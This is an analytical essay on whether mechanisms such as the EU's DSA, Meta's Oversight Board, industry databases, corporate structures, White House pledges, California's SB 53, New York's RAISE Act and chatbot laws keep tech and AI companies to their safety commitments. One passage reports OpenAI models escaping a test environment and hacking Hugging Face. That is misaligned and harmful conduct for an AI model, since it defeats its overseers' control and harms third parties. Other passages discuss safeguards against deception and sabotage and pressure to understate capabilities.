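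In January 2025, Meta loosened its rule on hateful conduct worldwide, including in Europe, so the DSA did not prevent that change. But Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States. Dropping fact-checkers in Europe would have removed one of the ways Meta reduces a risk that the DSA requires it to assess. Mark Zuckerberg evidently expected resistance in Europe, since he complained about European censorship in the same announcement. Meta may also have wanted to try Community Notes at home first, so it is uncertain how much the law influenced the decision.

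The DSA also could not keep X in the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which the company left in May 2023. In January 2026, after the sexualized images had spread, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform in Europe. So far the law has produced documents, investigations and one large fine over transparency, and it may have kept one loosening out of Europe. It would fit an assistant awkwardly, since most of its duties concern services that store and spread users' posts.

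### A board with a trust fund and a council without one

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has more independence than most bodies a company creates for itself. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot simply take back money it has already given. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it need not adopt them.

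The binding rulings have been easy for Meta to obey, because restoring one video takes almost no effort. The Board's advisory role has worked best when Meta wanted advice. For instance, Meta asked the Board in 2022 whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. The Board told it to reassess each claim, and Meta narrowed the rule afterward, in June 2023.

Meta did not need the Oversight Board's consent to change its content rules in January 2025, and the Board could not delay the changes. The Board initially welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. In April it criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily, asked it to assess their effect on human rights, and recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the new rule. But in the same set of decisions, it agreed that Meta should leave up two videos criticizing transgender people's access to bathrooms and sports. The Board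 remained in place and could still criticize Meta in public, but Meta did not keep the old thresholds.

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had existed since 2016 and had around 100 members by the end, including groups concerned with child safety, suicide and civil rights. It had no budget of its own and no power over any decision. Twitter disbanded it by email in December 2022, shortly before a scheduled meeting. Comparing the two bodies suggests that separate funding and a written charter help an institution last, which is useful, but much less so than making the company's rules last.

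Advisers who cannot block a decision can still influence it if they have allies. OpenAI's advisers could not veto erotica in ChatGPT, but their warnings became public while investors also doubted the plan.

### Industry bodies and contracts

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its members share fingerprints of terrorist videos and images, much as they do for child abuse material. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, members shared fingerprints of more than 800 versions of the video. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload.

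A shared database makes enforcement easier, which is probably why this form of cooperation has lasted. Each member still decides what to do when a post matches an entry, so the database doesn't set a common threshold. The forum has also had little need to hold reluctant members to their commitments, since platforms gain almost nothing by hosting terrorist videos and an EU law now requires them to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

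Outside companies can enforce a rule by contract if the platform can't do without them. In December 2020, after a newspaper column about videos of abused children on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Pornhub had banned new uploads from unverified users two days earlier, but it removed the millions of existing videos from unverified users only after it lost card payments. It has kept the verification rule. Advertisers had much less power over Twitter, because Musk was willing to lose them.

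Contracts of this kind also depend on the partner's willingness to enforce them. Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, from its App Store after the Capitol riot and let it return once it agreed to stricter moderation on iPhones. In January 2026 three senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok over the sexualized images, but both apps stayed. A store loses far more by removing X than by removing Parler, so this mechanism may be weakest against the largest companies.

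A contract can keep an AI company's limits in place, as Anthropic showed when it refused to give up two limits on military use. But the customer in that case was demanding that Anthropic loosen them, and the limits held because Anthropic was willing to lose the contract.

### Public benefit corporations and trusts

Several AI companies have tried to build their commitments into their ownership. A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This protects managers who turn down profits for the sake of safety, but does little to make them do so. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so being harmed by a company's product does not give someone the right to sue under it. A company can also give up the status. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped that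 status by May 2024.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive of the business it controlled, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares in the company, threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had not dismissed him over a specific safety threshold, so the episode did not test one directly. It did show that staff and investors can undo a board's decision if they are willing to rebuild the company elsewhere.

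When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that require directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions and allow a safety committee to stop a release. This arrangement is sturdier than the 2023 one because officials can enforce promises made to them. It will be hardest to uphold if the committee and management disagree about a profitable model.

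Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's directors, was in place while Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The trustees may have thought the change was right. If so, the structure worked as intended, but it protects the company's judgment rather than any particular promise.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence of each indicator in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

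| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce, Adobe | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

(The study prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages work only if the figure is 50%.)

The average was about 53%. Scores varied even more by commitment:

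| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made neither and passed automatically |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All joined a forum, but only two shared with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

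Under the other commitments, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their safety teams adequate resources or authority.

The study can't establish that companies kept the easy promises and broke the hard ones, though they may have. A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may reasonably keep quiet about how it guards its weights. The two scorers also agreed on only 76% of their initial judgments, partly because the commitments were vague.

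The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, much of the apparent compliance would have happened without the commitments. Nobody formally withdrew the commitments, so they remained in place after the administration that obtained them left office, but unmonitored commitments can remain in place indefinitely whether or not companies follow them.

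### California's SB 53 and the right to rewrite

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some of these promises legally binding from January 1, 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. When releasing a new model, the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance, though this does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

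A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, or anyone to approve the justification. So a company that promises to pause at a certain threshold may not ignore the promise while it is in the framework, but it can remove the promise and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

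The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, only the state attorney general can bring a case, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's reported rate in early 2026, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would rarely change a decision. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would hurt more, especially if the company sells to banks and hospitals or has shareholders who could sue over misleading statements.

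Violations are also hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

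The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to keep a model with this rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which its tests indicated this model lacked. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance."

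OpenAI may well have intended this reading, because a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But the company published the reading in the safety report for the model that the reading excused. It also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests. A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original text was perfectly clear.

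The dispute exposes a gap in SB 53. OpenAI had to publish a revised text and a justification if it changed its framework, but nothing new if it only clarified it. The company first decides which it has done, and a court may never review that decision. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there has been no public ruling.

### Thinner promises for the lawyers

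Making a promise binding can also lead a company to promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding protections to them. Anthropic's detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. If Gallagher's description is fair, Anthropic could weaken its main policy in February 2026 without changing the framework it had written for the law.

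OpenAI followed in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. This risk is closely related to persuasion, which the company had chosen to drop from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, which probably explains why OpenAI restored a similar category, at least on paper.

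It is less clear whether OpenAI has applied those tiers. Forlini (2026) reports a second set of allegations from the Midas Project in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. It published a detailed assessment of Astra under that framework. But SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments a company makes under the framework it has adopted for the law, so publishing a different assessment may not be enough. Private assessments wouldn't be enough either, at least for the risks that count as catastrophic.

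OpenAI disclosed a more serious event in July. Its models had escaped a test environment, and they went on to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had proposed a broader bill that the governor vetoed. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state also opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI.

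Older laws against deceiving consumers may turn out to matter as much. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings. A suit of this kind doesn't depend on what a company chose to put in its framework, but it could discourage companies from making safety promises at all.

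### New York and Brussels

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. As in California, they must justify any changes to it.

New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it applied to anyone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that an early version required outside evaluations, but the signed version did not. California legislators added and then removed a similar requirement while drafting SB 53. Laws change more slowly than company policies, but companies and others can press to weaken them in much the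 same way.

Illinois kept the requirement. Its SB 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory, so it could become a useful comparison with the other two states.

New York is still building the staff to enforce its RAISE Act. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state attorney general created a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

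The EU has heavier penalties and closer supervision. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office each change to its framework, with the reasons for it, within five business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has the underlying legal duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The power is only a few months old, so nobody knows yet whether the Commission will use it against a developer that has weakened a promise.

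### Laws on companion chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, set a minimum that a company can't remove by editing its own policy. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Since November 2025, New York has required chatbot operators to detect suicidal thoughts.

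SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If 20,000 users could show that a missing safeguard injured them, the minimum damages would total $20 million, and the users could sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. This is close to the kind of liability that should lead companies to tighten thresholds and keep them tight.

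Neither law has been tested in a period when companies badly wanted to loosen these safeguards. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI were already tightening their rules for minors because of lawsuits and publicity, so their compliance now is weak evidence that the laws would keep the safeguards in place later.

### Attempts to override state law

A state law lasts only as long as Congress does not preempt it and the courts do not strike it down. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous.

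Later proposals paired an override of state laws with federal rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would have combined a federal framework with a three-year override. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators wrote in September, which would also override state AI laws but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft could make safeguards more durable, since it would replace companies' duty to follow their own rules with one they can't rewrite. A federal override with weak duties would make safeguards less durable in all fifty states.

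In his order, Trump told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. Child safety has the broadest agreement of any subject, and it got an exception here too, so the federal government is probably less likely to override the chatbot laws than SB 53.

### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

A joint promise could solve the matching problem, because if every company kept the same safeguard, none would lose customers to a less careful rival. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay new products could easily be challenged under that law, and good intentions are a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that they could not defend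 the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

Some cooperation is much safer. Companies can generally share research about risks, write technical standards through a fair and open process, and lobby together for a law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, does work of this kind. Its six members averaged 74% in the White House study, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. However, all six were among the seven original signatories, so membership itself may have contributed little.

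On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The suit looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because companies can respond to the same danger in the same way without an agreement.

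Even a weak lawsuit can be effective. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies over an alleged boycott. Within days, although no court had ruled against it, the federation suspended its Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which had written common standards on where ads should appear. The federation said the lawsuit had drained its limited resources.

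A formal antitrust exemption would reduce this risk but might also protect collusion over prices or customers. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November 2026, most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law leaves a company free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did that month, because doing so involves no agreement with anyone. However, competition makes these unilateral promises the hardest to keep.

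### The case against making rules last

Some lasting rules are bad ones. If a law had required Facebook to remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made, the company could not have dropped the rule when scientific opinion shifted. A 2018 American law against online sex trafficking, which Congress has not repealed, made platforms liable for some of what users posted. Craigslist closed its personal ads before the law took effect, and sex workers complained that the law cut them off from safer ways of finding and screening clients. Three years later, government auditors found only one prosecution under its new criminal provision.

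The problem should be worse for AI, where a threshold can become obsolete within months. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed standards for much the same reason.

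Rigid promises can also distort the capability assessments they depend on. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a company that can't change its threshold has more reason to lower its estimate of the model's capabilities, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than an edited policy.

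This is a good argument against freezing numerical thresholds in a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies revise their promises alone. Gallagher suggests financial accounting as a model, in which an independent board writes the standards, a federal agency oversees the board, and companies can't rewrite the rules their auditors apply. Such a board could loosen a threshold that proved mistaken, but it might come to depend on the companies for its experts. The risk of entrenchment is also much smaller for some subjects than others. New evidence may well change what counts as a dangerous claim about a vaccine, but it is very unlikely to show that sexual images of children are harmless.

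Outside criticism can also push a company to restore a promise, but so far it has had little effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing. Even when Anthropic slowed down that November, it did not restore its general promise to pause.

The table rates the evidence that each mechanism kept a commitment in place after the commitment became burdensome. A low rating can mean that the mechanism failed or that nobody has tested it.

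| Mechanism | Best case | Failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law and compulsory reporting | Bans on child abuse material | Weaker detection at Twitter in late 2022 | Strong for written rules, moderate for enforcement |
| Digital Services Act | Meta kept fact-checkers in Europe | Meta's looser hate speech rule applied there too | Weak |
| Independent board | Meta obeys rulings on single posts | No say over the changes of January 2025 | Strong for cheap rulings, weak for policy |
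| Advisory council | OpenAI's advisers helped stop adult mode | Twitter disbanded its council by email | Weak |
| Industry database | Copies of the Christchurch video | No common threshold | Moderate, but cooperation was cheap |
| Contracts with essential partners | Pornhub and the card companies | Apple and Google kept X and Grok | Moderate |
| Corporate structure | State conditions on OpenAI, still untested | OpenAI's board in 2023, xAI's dropped status | Weak |
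| Voluntary pledges to government | Reporting of models' capabilities | Little public evidence on securing weights | Weak |
| Laws enforcing a company's own framework | Public reasons for each change | Thin legal frameworks, no ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex | Weak |
| EU code of practice | Return of manipulation risk to OpenAI's framework | Meta refused to sign | Too early |
| Chatbot laws with private lawsuits | Required safeguards for suicidal users | None documented | Too early |
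| Agreements among rivals | Shared safety research | Advertisers' alliance closed after a lawsuit | Weak |
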